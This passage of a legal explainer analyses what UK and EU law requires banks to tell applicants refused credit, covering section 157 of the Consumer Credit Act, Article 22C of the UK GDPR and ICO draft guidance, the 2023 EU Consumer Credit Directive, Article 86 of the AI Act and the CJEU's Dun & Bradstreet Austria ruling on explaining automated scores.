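If the refusal was solely automated, the bank must also have the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR in place. The ICO's draft guidance chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) quotes the list. Article 22C(2)(a) requires measures that give the applicant "information about decisions" of this kind "taken in relation to the data subject". The other safeguards let the applicant make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

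The statute does not specify what the information must contain, how detailed it must be or exactly when the bank must provide it. Article 22C also requires the safeguards to comply with any regulations under Article 22D(3), so the government could set more detailed requirements. Until it does, the meaning depends on how the ICO and the courts interpret a few general words.

The ICO interprets the legal requirements broadly. It wants the lender to help the person understand how it reached the decision, including which aspects of their own case influenced it. In the ICO's loan example, the applicant might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. In the ICO's view, they could not challenge the decision without this information.

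The article's wording supports some parts of this reading better than others. The bank must "provide" information but only "enable" people to use the other safeguards, which suggests that it should give the information without being asked. The ICO also describes the safeguards as including information that organisations give "proactively". The words "taken in relation to the data subject" suggest that the information should be about the decision on that person, not the system in general.

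The duty to provide "information about" a decision may not require the bank to disclose the factors behind a refusal. A bank could argue that it meets the duty by telling the applicant the result, that software produced it, and how to challenge it. It could also argue that Articles 13 to 15 of the UK GDPR expressly require "meaningful information about the logic involved", so Parliament could have repeated those words here if it had wanted to require an explanation.

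The ICO argues from the purpose of the information, which is to help people decide whether to challenge the result. Someone who knows only that the computer refused them does not know whether to send a payslip, dispute a missed payment or accept the decision. This is the better argument, because the bank's narrow reading would leave the applicant with a right to contest a decision without knowing what to contest. But no court has yet endorsed it, and a lender could argue from the different wording in Articles 13 to 15.

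On either reading, a privacy notice is not enough. Another chapter of the draft describes an online retailer that explains at sign-up how it will use purchase history and a soft credit check to decide whether to offer credit. That explanation tells future customers how the system works in general and satisfies a different requirement, the right to be informed. After a refusal, the ICO expects the lender to give information about the actual outcome, so a bank cannot comply with Article 22C by linking to the credit-scoring page that every applicant saw before applying.

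### What the ICO says lenders must and should do

The draft separates what organisations "must" do from what they "should" do. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the introduction to the guidance, describes it as a mixture of the law, the regulator's interpretation and its recommendations. "Must" therefore conveys what the ICO thinks the law requires, which can go beyond what the statute expressly states. For a refused credit card application, the main points are:

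| Subject | What the bank must do, according to the ICO | What the bank should do, according to the ICO |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning | Give a concise explanation of the rationale for the decision about this person | Explain how and why it reached the decision, including the factors that contributed |
| The data | Understand the rules or factors behind the decision well enough to explain them | Tell the person whether it used profiling and whether another controller's data influenced the result |
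| The effect | Tell the person what the decision's actual impact is | Include the impact on the specific person in the explanation |
| Ways to challenge | Explain how to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Give this explanation at the same time as the decision |
| The wording | Use clear and plain language | Avoid overly technical accounts of algorithms or code |
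| Records | Apply the safeguards consistently | Use a system with an audit trail of the key decision points, and be able to verify the results |

The two columns overlap on the most important point, the reasons for the refusal. The bank "must" give the rationale but only "should" name the factors, and in a credit refusal it is hard to see how it could do one without the other. If the system refused an applicant because of two missed payments and a high card balance, those factors are the rationale. The bank could perhaps leave out minor factors, or the fact that its system used profiling, and still meet the "must", but it could not explain the refusal without naming any factors.

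The example on first direct's website, that the applicant did not pass the bank's credit score, probably falls short of this standard. It identifies the stage at which the application failed, which is more than section 157 requires. But it is true of everyone who scored below the cut-off, so the applicant cannot learn from it which aspects of their case counted against them.

A refusal is harder to explain when a low score from a credit reference agency decided it. A bank that has the score but not the model behind it can hardly give the rationale or, as the ICO puts it, "understand the underlying rules" and factors involved. It would need the agency to send the main factors along with the score. Without them, the bank might still point to entries in the raw data that plausibly lowered the score, but it would be guessing, and the applicant could waste months improving the wrong thing.

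The requirement to describe the decision's "actual impact" could cover consequences beyond the refusal itself that the applicant does not know about, such as Halifax's 30-day bar on new applications after a refusal. Telling them about the bar could save them from another hard search for an application that has no chance of success.

The ICO also argues that explaining refusals clearly can save lenders work. Applicants who get unclear or incomplete information may ask for a human review just to find out what happened. Some of them will have no grounds for a challenge and would have accepted the refusal had they understood it.

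None of this guidance is final. The ICO published the revised draft on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law firm Freeths' note *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The ICO said it would withdraw the previous version once it had finalised the new one, and that the guidance would inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists "our forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps.

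Article 22C has applied since 5 February 2026, so a bank cannot wait for the ICO's final guidance before providing information. It can dispute a particular "must" in the draft, because draft guidance does not bind a court and the ICO may soften or tighten the wording after the consultation. But the ICO enforces the UK GDPR, so a bank that ignored its published interpretation would be taking a risk. An applicant who writes to a bank should therefore cite Article 22C(2)(a) for the right to information and use the draft to show what the regulator expects that information to contain.

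### FCA rules and industry standards

The FCA's Consumer Duty applies to a lender's communications whether or not software made the decision. Its consumer understanding outcome requires firms to give retail customers information that they are likely to understand and that equips them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. This general communications standard does not list what a refusal notice must contain or expressly require the lender to give its main reason for refusing.

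An applicant can still argue that a bare refusal fails the standard. Refused applicants must decide whether to correct their credit file, wait or apply elsewhere, which can leave another hard search on the file. They cannot decide well without knowing whether the problem was a missed payment or their employment status. The bank would reply that it has met their needs by naming the agency and telling them how to ask for more information, and that the duty lets it choose how to do so. The applicant's argument is stronger when the notice is misleading or impossible to understand than when it is clear but short.

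The creditworthiness and affordability rules in the FCA's consumer credit sourcebook (CONC) mainly concern whether the bank should lend, so they can explain why it refused. They do not appear to add an express duty to tell the applicant the main reason for refusal.

This fits HM Treasury's description of the FCA's approach as "outcomes-based principles" with less prescription. Such rules can adapt to an unusual case, but an applicant cannot point to a missing item as they can under section 157. Some consumer groups made a similar point to the Treasury about credit information more broadly, arguing that some prescription helps people compare products.

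The Standards of Lending Practice are a voluntary industry code, so they bind only the lenders that subscribe to them. A commitment to explain refusals under such a code does not create a statutory right, and neither does a promise on a bank's own website, such as first direct's promise to give the principal reason. Both are still worth quoting in a complaint, particularly after an underwriter's decision, to which Article 22C does not apply. The applicant can ask the bank which code it follows and hold it to its own published policy.

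No UK rule requires every lender to tell applicants the main reason for every refusal. The closest is the ICO's reading of Article 22C, which applies only to solely automated decisions. A bank may therefore owe a fuller explanation to an applicant refused by software alone than to one refused by an underwriter.

### Reform of the Consumer Credit Act

On current plans, section 157 will remain for now, even though the government is replacing much of the Consumer Credit Act. Responsibility for consumer credit moved to the FCA in 2014, when the government repealed over 80 of the Act's provisions and kept 167. In May 2026, HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, set out its plans for the remaining provisions. It will repeal most of the duties to disclose information, and the FCA will consult and then replace them with its own rules where it thinks this appropriate. The Treasury does not expect the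 new rules to copy the old ones.

Those duties and their reform have little direct effect on refused applicants, because most of the duties concern people who are about to get credit or already have it. They cover information before the contract, copies of agreements, regular statements, and notices about arrears and default. In its announcement, *Consumer Credit Act reformed to protect consumers and support modern finance*, the government promises that consumer testing will inform the new rules.

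Annex A of the Treasury's statement covers each provision of the Act. It marks section 157 "Retain", while some other sections are marked "Retain and amend". It also marks as "Retain" sections 158 to 160, on disclosure and correction by agencies, and the sections on enforcement, penalties and defences. The annex's summary of the section 157 duty mentions the agency's name and address but omits the telephone number. The requirement to give the number remains, because the plan is to keep the section unamended.

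The offence in section 157 came closer to being repealed. The Treasury consulted in 2025 on whether to keep all the Act's criminal offences, repeal all of them, or repeal all except those on minors and on canvassing away from business premises. The last two options would have removed the section 157 offence. Lenders and other industry respondents called the offences obsolete and pointed to the FCA's own enforcement powers. Consumer groups wanted to keep them and argued that the lack of prosecutions proved they worked as a deterrent. That evidence is weak, because prosecutions would also be lacking if nobody enforced the law. The government sided with the consumer groups, and its list of offences to keep includes those relating to credit reference agencies.

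It will, however, abolish the automatic sanctions that can make a credit agreement unenforceable or stop a lender from charging interest when the lender breaks certain rules. Linklaters, a law firm, likewise summarises the change as removing the sanctions but keeping the agency provisions and the offences. A refused applicant loses nothing by this change, because they have no credit agreement to enforce.

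The Financial Services and Markets Bill will carry out the reform. A minister told the House of Lords that Clause 1 and Schedule 1 repeal large parts of the Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] 2026-27 (Ministerial Extracts Only)* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, reported concerns in the Lords about consumer protection, redress, legal certainty and parliamentary oversight. The Bill moved to the House of Commons on 15 September. By 27 November it appeared to have reached committee stage there and had not received Royal Assent, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The government's policy is to keep section 157, but Parliament could still amend the Bill.

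The old provisions will not all end as soon as the Bill passes. The Treasury intends to time the changes so that firms can prepare for the FCA's rules. In its August update, *Consumer Credit Act 1974 (CCA) reform* (2026), the law firm TLT did not expect those rules for some time. The FCA could use its consultation to propose a duty to give the main reason for every refusal, which would close the gap between automated and human decisions. For now, banks should keep section 157 in their refusal templates.

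### Checklist for a UK refusal notice

The checklist covers an unsecured credit card application. Items marked "guidance" come from the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 and apply only to solely automated decisions.

| What the notice should contain | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the bank based the refusal on information from a credit reference agency | Whenever it did, unless an exception in section 157(2A) applies | Statute: Consumer Credit Act 1974, section 157(A1)(a) |
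| The agency's name, address and telephone number | As above | Statute: Consumer Credit Act 1974, section 157(A1)(b) |
| Information about the decision | Solely automated refusals | Statute: UK GDPR, Article 22C(2)(a) |
| A concise explanation of why the system refused this applicant | Solely automated refusals | Guidance ("must") |
| The actual impact of the decision | Solely automated refusals | Guidance ("must") |
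| How to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Solely automated refusals | Guidance ("must"; "should" for including it with the refusal); the statute requires the bank to make all three possible |
| The contributing factors, any profiling and any influence of another controller's data | Solely automated refusals | Guidance ("should") |
| Wording that the applicant is likely to understand and can act on | All refusals | Regulator's rule: FCA Consumer Duty |
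| The main reason for the refusal, where an underwriter took the decision | If the bank has committed itself to giving it | Industry standard or the bank's own promise |

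## What EU consumer credit law and the AI Act add

In the EU, unlike the UK, a refused applicant can demand an explanation of the bank's assessment even if an underwriter made the final decision. The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives applicants this right whenever the assessment involved automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also includes a right to an explanation, but it will rarely help someone refused a consumer credit card and probably has no practical effect yet.

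The directive covers consumer credit of up to €100,000, including ordinary credit cards. But member states may exempt certain deferred debit cards, which take the holder's spending from their bank account on a fixed date, usually once a month, without interest. Whether someone refused one of these cards has rights under the directive therefore depends on the country.

### The right to an explanation and a review

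Article 18(8) applies "where the creditworthiness assessment involves the use of automated processing of personal data". In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the applicant then has a right to human intervention, which consists of the right to:

- request and obtain a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and "its significance and effects on the decision" (point (a));
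- express their own point of view to the lender (point (b));
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the credit (point (c)).

The GDPR lists human intervention separately from the right to information, whereas EU consumer credit law makes the explanation part of the human intervention. This suggests that a person at the bank must at least take responsibility for the explanation, and that an automatic reply with a standard list of reasons would not be enough.

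Point (a) does not specify how detailed the explanation of the logic must be. Recital 56 includes "the main variables" in the explanation, so a bank that discloses a low score but not the facts that lowered it would struggle to meet that standard. The word "risks" refers to the automated processing, so it probably means the risk that the system misjudges someone, not the risk that the applicant defaults. The bank might have to explain, for example, that the score depends on other lenders' entries, which could be out of date.

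The words "significance and effects on the decision" could matter most in practice. In Germany, claimants against the credit agency SCHUFA have often lost because they could not prove how strongly a bank had relied on the agency's score. Article 18(8) requires the bank to tell them. If the bank says it refused because of the score, the applicant has the evidence to demand an explanation from the agency under the SCHUFA Holding ruling.

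This duty falls on the lender alone, with no exception for a bank that bought a score from an agency without knowing the model behind it. The bank would need the agency to supply the main factors. It also could not easily claim to have no record of the assessment, because Article 18(4) requires lenders to document their procedures and keep the information they used.

The right to a review is worded more weakly, as the applicant can "request and obtain" an explanation but only "request" a review. A bank would still have a poor argument for declining a review, because the opening words of Article 18(8) entitle the applicant to obtain human intervention, which includes the review. Recital 56 says only that a review need not lead to the granting of credit. Even after a review, Article 18(6) allows the bank to lend only if the assessment indicates that the applicant is likely to repay as agreed,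 so new evidence or a corrected error will usually help more than an appeal for leniency.

### Why "involves" covers more than "solely"

Suppose a bank refuses all credit card applicants who score below 593, approves those who score 668 or more, and sends the rest to an underwriter. An applicant scores 640. The underwriter, who is free to approve the card, reads the applicant's payslips and bank statements and refuses because the applicant has too little money left each month.

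Article 18(8) of the directive covers this refusal because the assessment included a score that software calculated from personal data. It applies even though a person really made the decision, which takes the refusal outside Article 22 of the EU GDPR. The applicant does not have to show that the score decided the outcome, or that losing one credit card affected them significantly.

Point (a) also requires an explanation of "the assessment of creditworthiness", which includes more than the automated processing. The bank would therefore have to explain that the score was too low for automatic approval, which facts lowered it, and that the underwriter then refused because of the applicant's monthly budget.

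It is less clear how little automation is enough to trigger Article 18(8). In data protection law, "processing" includes storing or retrieving data, so on a literal reading the article would apply whenever an underwriter opened a file on a computer. A lender could reply that recital 56 is about systems that evaluate people, and that software does not evaluate anyone by displaying a payslip. Both readings cover credit scores and policy rules that software applies to an applicant's credit history. EU lenders therefore cannot avoid Article 18(8) by arguing, as a UK bank might under the ICO's draft guidance, that a person took the decision when they wrote the rule.

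The directive has a gap at the fraud stage. If the bank rejects an application because it suspects a stolen identity, it may never have assessed creditworthiness. Article 18(8) would not apply in that case, and the applicant would have to rely on the GDPR.

### What the refusal notice must contain

Two provisions set out what an EU bank must tell a refused applicant without being asked.

| Provision | When it applies | What the bank must tell the applicant | When |
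|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18(9), first sentence | Every refusal | That it has refused the application and, where relevant, where to find debt advice | Without delay |
| Article 18(9), second sentence | "Where applicable" | That the assessment is based on automated processing, that the applicant has a right to "human assessment", and how to contest the decision | With the refusal, on a natural reading |
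| Article 19(6) | The bank refuses on the basis of a database search | The result of the search, the details of the database and the categories of data taken into account | Without undue delay and free of charge |

Article 18(9) does not require the bank to give its reasons in the notice. The applicant learns that they can have an explanation and must then ask for it.

Under Article 18(9), the refusal notice must mention automated processing if the assessment is "based on" it, whereas the right to an explanation under Article 18(8) arises if the assessment merely "involves" it. A bank could rely on the narrower wording to leave the information out when an underwriter made the decision. But Article 18(8) also requires member states to ensure that consumers know about their right to human intervention whenever the assessment involves automated processing. It is therefore safer for a bank to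 include the information in every refusal that followed a score.

Article 19(6) covers public and private databases, so it applies to a central bank's credit register as well as a commercial agency's file. It gives the applicant more information than UK law does. Under section 157 of the Consumer Credit Act, a UK bank must identify the agency but need not disclose what the agency told it. An EU bank must give "the result of such consultation", which most naturally means what the database returned, such as two missed payments on a loan. If the agency returned only a score, the result is less informative, but the categories of data, such as arrears or existing loans, help to narrow down the cause.

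These details may also show that the bank's assessment was too narrow. Under Article 18(11), an assessment "shall not be based exclusively on the consumer's credit history". Lenders commonly check credit risk before affordability, so they may refuse someone because of their credit file without looking at their income. An applicant refused in this way could argue that the bank breached Article 18(11). The bank could reply that the directive requires a thorough assessment only "before concluding a credit agreement", and that a lender that refuses an application doesn't conclude one. The rules are meant to prevent irresponsible lending, which supports the bank's argument, but the sentence on credit history contains no exception for refusals.

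### How the 2008 directive compares

The European Union's *Directive 2008/48/EC* (2008) required much less. If a lender refused credit because of a database search, it had to tell the consumer the result and identify the database. This rule did not require the lender to disclose the categories of data or explain the logic of a score, and it gave the consumer no right to a review. It did not apply when a bank refused credit because of its own scorecard, without a database search.

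The UK's duty to name the credit reference agency in the refusal, without waiting for a request, comes from the 2008 directive, which the UK implemented as a member state. Since Brexit, the UK has kept that duty and the EU has added to it. A bank operating in both markets therefore needs different refusal templates, because a notice that complies with section 157 will usually not satisfy Articles 18 and 19.

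### How member states apply the directive

A directive takes effect through national law. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt their versions and had to apply them a year later.

Germany is one of the countries that have passed legislation. Section 30(6) of its Federal Data Protection Act uses the directive's wider trigger, and its new scoring law also places a duty on the companies that produce scores. A German applicant can therefore ask the bank what part the score played in its decision, and ask the scoring company how it arrived at the score.

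Member states have little freedom to change these rights. Article 42 of the directive prohibits national provisions that diverge from its harmonised rules unless the directive allows it. Article 18(11) lets member states decide whether to make lenders consult a database, but Articles 18(8), 18(9) and 19(6) give them no similar choice. EU law might therefore prevent a country from requiring every notice to state the main reason for refusal. Under Article 43, consumers cannot waive these rights.

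If a country has not passed its law implementing the directive in time, an applicant is in a weaker position, because under general EU law a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. The applicant can still ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and may have a claim for damages against the state. But the GDPR remains a more practical way to find out why a bank refused them credit.

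Article 47 does not settle which directive applies when someone applied for credit before 20 November 2026 and the bank refused them afterwards. It keeps the 2008 directive in force for credit agreements that already existed on that date, but a refused applicant has no agreement. The new duties concern the refusal itself, which is a good reason to apply them to any refusal from that date onwards.

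### What Article 86 of the AI Act requires

Article 86(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives a right to an explanation to people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system. They must ask the deployer for it, which is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that runs its own scoring system is the deployer.

The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant's own view of the harm therefore matters, but a court still decides whether the effect is significant. There is no fundamental right to credit, so an applicant would do better to cite discrimination or the protection of their personal data.

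The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things:

- **The role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure.** The bank might explain that the score led directly to the refusal, or that it only sent the application to an underwriter.
- **The main elements of the decision.** These would presumably include the grounds for refusal, such as recent arrears or insufficient income.

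Article 86 of the AI Act does not expressly require the deployer to explain the system's logic. But it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output and does not require them to be based solely on it, so it can still apply when an underwriter signs off on the decision.

The article may not cover refusals based on a credit reference agency's score, because it applies only to a decision "taken by the deployer". When an agency runs the scoring system and sells the score to a bank, the agency is the deployer but the bank makes the credit decision, so on a literal reading neither owes an explanation. A court could avoid this result by following SCHUFA Holding and treating the score as the agency's own decision. It could also find that a bank which requests scores from the agency's system is using that system under the bank's own authority, and is therefore a deployer.

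The biggest limit for credit card applicants is Article 86(3), under which the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. Article 86 therefore adds little for consumers in the EU, because they can get an explanation from the bank under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive and, after a solely automated decision, under the GDPR too. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, similarly argues that the right may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR's.

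Article 86 could still help people outside the directive. A self-employed plumber who applies for a business credit card is not acting as a consumer, so Article 18(8) does not apply. If an underwriter made the decision, the GDPR probably gives the plumber no right to learn the logic of the score. Article 86 could then provide the only right to an explanation, if the scoring system counts as high-risk.

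### Which credit scoring systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, sorts common uses as follows:

| Covered by point 5(b) | Not covered by point 5(b) |
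|---|---|
| A system that scores a person from their payment behaviour and income to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage | A system that helps applicants to understand or fill in the form |
| A credit agency's system whose scores another company uses to decide on a loan, housing or a phone contract | A system that handles complaints about a refusal without reassessing creditworthiness |
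| | A system that only monitors risk after the bank has granted credit |
| | A system used only for loans secured on investments, which the Commission does not regard as an essential private service |

The plumber's business credit card falls between these examples. Point 5(b) refers to natural persons, not consumers, which favours including it. But point 5 as a whole concerns "essential" services, and the Commission's examples of essential credit are consumer loans and mortgages.

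For the AI Act to apply, a credit scoring tool must also be an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. Software that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy does not infer, because it only applies a rule that a person wrote. A machine learning model clearly meets the definition. Traditional scorecards are harder to classify because statistical analysis of past loans usually determines the points, which looks like inference, but the finished scorecard only adds them up. The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem because adding up points automatically is automated processing, whether or not it is AI.

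### Whether Article 86 has any effect yet

Article 86 appears to have kept its original starting date of 2 August 2026, as listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The 2026 amendments left the dates they did not address unchanged, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. But they postponed the Article 6(2) rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk until 2 December 2027.

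A bank can argue that until then no credit scoring system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant can answer that the article refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the amendments did not postpone the annex. The bank's argument is somewhat better, because the annex's heading describes the listed systems as those "referred to in Article 6(2)".

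Even if the applicant wins that argument, Article 111(2) is a further obstacle. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the amended wording. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed date of 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Every scoring system that a bank uses today falls into this group. On the text, then, no private bank currently has to answer an Article 86 request about a credit card refusal. The exceptions stated in Article 111(2), such as those for prohibited AI practices and for systems intended for public authorities, do not cover a private bank's credit scoring. This weakens the objection an applicant could raise that the article is meant to protect investments in existing products,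 not to suspend individual rights.

Existing systems may stay exempt after the delay ends. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that an existing type of system keeps its exemption as long as its design stays the same. A bank that kept using its 2026 scorecard in 2028 could therefore still fall outside Article 86, while a competitor with a new model would have to comply. Lenders update their models as they collect more data on defaults, and it is uncertain whether recalculating the points in an existing scorecard would count as a significant change of design.

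### The three EU laws compared

The GDPR column below reflects the current text. Proposed amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), by the law firm Covington, explains that the GDPR requires controllers to tell people about automated decision-making both in their privacy information and in response to an access request.

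| | EU GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision, as most courts read Article 15(1)(h) | Any refusal for the basic notice; a refusal based on a database search for the database details; an assessment that involves automated processing for the explanation | A significant decision based on a high-risk AI system, if no other EU law gives the right |
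| Who must answer | The controller: the bank for its own decision, and the agency if the bank drew strongly on its score | The lender | The deployer that took the decision |
| Content | That automated decision-making exists, meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | In the notice: the refusal, the rights to human assessment and to contest, and any database details. On request: the assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
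| Timing | When the controller collects the data, and within one month of an access request, which it can extend by two months | The refusal without delay and database details without undue delay; no fixed deadline for the explanation | On request, with no fixed deadline; probably no practical effect before 2 December 2027, and possibly later for existing systems |

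## Answering a request for the logic behind the decision

An applicant who wants more detail than the refusal notice gives can send the bank an access request under Article 15 of the EU or UK GDPR. The bank must then supply the data it holds on them and, if the refusal was a solely automated decision, explain the logic involved. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what that explanation must achieve. The ruling binds courts in the EU but not in the UK, where the ICO, in draft guidance, asks for somewhat less in reply to an access request.

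### General information first, an individual explanation on request

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU GDPR entitles a person to be told of any automated decision-making and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bank, as controller, must also tell them "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for them. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) use the same words but require the bank to give this information without being asked.

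The UK versions, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, are almost identical. They now refer to automated decisions that require safeguards under Article 22C, where the EU text refers to Article 22.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU said that the right of access "forms a whole" with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which use the same wording. When someone applies, there is no result to explain, so the bank can only describe its system in general terms, for example by saying that it scores applicants on their payment history, income and existing debts and refuses those below a cut-off. After a refusal, the bank can explain how the system dealt with that applicant. A bank that answers an access request with a link to its privacy notice therefore gives only the general information.

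The "envisaged consequences" are easy to overlook. In guidelines that the CJEU cites, EU data protection authorities recommend explaining them with "real, tangible examples". For a credit card, the bank could say that a low score may lead to a refusal, a lower limit or a higher interest rate.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer known as CK because, according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, she was not sufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more than it already had because of a trade secret.

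The agency had told CK her score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. If, for example, her age, sex and address each counted for a third, she would still not know whether her address had raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

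The score showed that CK had very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

The 2019 judgment became final, but the City Council of Vienna, the enforcing authority, rejected CK's application to enforce it. The council held that the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since the judgment. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to determine exactly what the agency must disclose. The 2019 judgment had left that question open, and the court referred it to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU answered more than five years after the 2019 judgment.

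### The expert's list

The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had turned into factors for the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given CK for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

On a simple scorecard, someone who has lived at their address for less than two years might get 20 points, and someone who has been there for two to five years might get 35. Under the expert's proposal, an applicant in the first group would learn that the bank had used their moving date, that it was worth 20 points, where each interval begins and ends, and how the points add up. They could then recalculate the score themselves.

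The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the agency's answers were true. To allow this, the agency would have to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Advocate General Richard de la Tour's Opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), which advised the CJEU before it ruled, reports that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases, and not in anonymised form. That would have meant giving CK other people's credit profiles.

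### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

The CJEU held that a person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must use relevant information and be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The court did not adopt the expert's list.

The words "procedure" and "principles" come from a comparison of translations. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for "procedure" and the Polish a word for "principles". The translations of "meaningful" also vary. The Dutch and Portuguese texts use words for "useful", the Romanian uses a word for "relevant", and the German word, like the English, can mean either "intelligible" or "valuable". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both intelligible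 and useful.

The Court relied mainly on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h) of the EU GDPR. Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, but they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

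Paragraphs 59 to 61 of the judgment rule out three kinds of reply:

- The controller cannot just send a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm.
- It cannot send a detailed description of every step either, because that would not be concise and intelligible.
- It cannot refuse to explain because the processing is too complex.

The applicant must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A bank that chooses a machine learning model its own staff cannot interpret still has to explain the refusal.

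The Court clearly disagreed with the expert about the formula, which was a central part of the proposal. It did not say whether CK should receive the value for each factor or the intervals. Richard de la Tour had doubted that the CJEU could be as specific as the Vienna court wanted, because national courts apply the law to the facts. He thought the explanation should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, but the ruling does not mention weighting. A bank could therefore argue that it may list the factors without saying how much each mattered. That would often defeat the purpose of the right, because an applicant given a list of twelve factors would not know which one to contest. The bank should at least say which factors lowered the score most, even if it does not give the exact points.

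The Court objects to formulas because people would not understand them, which is less of a problem with a short scorecard. A bank could send applicants their points for each factor with a few sentences of explanation, which would be clearer than many written summaries. Richard de la Tour likewise accepted that a controller may volunteer technical details if it also helps the person understand them.

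The words "actually applied" also matter when the score was not the reason for the refusal. If a policy rule rejected someone because they had recently applied for the same card, an explanation of the scorecard would describe the wrong procedure. The same is true if the bank has changed its scorecard since the refusal and explains the new one. To answer correctly, the bank needs a record of the scorecard version, the data and the rule it used on the day of the refusal.

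### Explaining what would have changed the result

Paragraph 62 of the judgment suggests a simpler way to explain a score. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A bank giving this kind of counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant who scored 570 against a cut-off of 593 that, without the missed payment in March, they would have scored 601 and passed.

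Such an answer is short, reveals little about the scorecard and helps the applicant decide what to do. If they made the March payment, they know which entry to dispute, and if not, they know roughly how much that lowered their score.

But the Court said only that the national court "could", "inter alia", find a counterfactual sufficient, so one may not always be enough, and other forms of explanation remain possible. The paragraph also addresses only whether the explanation is transparent and intelligible. Paragraph 61 requires that the applicant be able to understand which data the system used, and a single counterfactual may not show that. In the example, the applicant learns about the missed payment but not about a high card balance that lost them even more points.

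It is safer for a bank to name the main data and factors first and then use the counterfactual to show how much they mattered. Paragraph 62 can be read as applying the general test to profiling, so that a counterfactual alone would be enough for a court, but that reading would let the bank pick whichever change it found most convenient to mention. Calculating a counterfactual is a separate problem, especially when several changes would each have led to approval.

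A counterfactual can also be true but of little use. An applicant who learns that they would have passed if they had been ten years older cannot act on this, although it may alert them to possible discrimination.

### Checking the data and explaining a different score

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the agency's account was accurate. The CJEU addressed this in paragraphs 63 to 65, where it distinguished the data from the explanation.

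The right to check one's data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from point (h), so it applies whether or not the refusal was solely automated. Someone refused by an underwriter can still get a copy of their data, even if they have no right to an explanation of the logic, and might find that the bank recorded their income as £2,300 a month instead of £3,200.

The applicant is also entitled to the profile that the company used. The CJEU considered that the agency might never have given CK the profile it had produced for the phone operator. If so, she could obtain it through her right of access, because data about her that a controller generates itself are still her personal data. If an applicant has a good score on an agency's website but the bank received a different one, sending the website score again does not answer a request for the score behind the refusal.

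If the two results differ, the explanation must cover the difference. The Court held that if the Vienna court confirmed the discrepancy, the agency would have to explain how it had obtained the result it actually used. It could not cite "equal weighting" to explain a good score when a bad score had led to the refusal.

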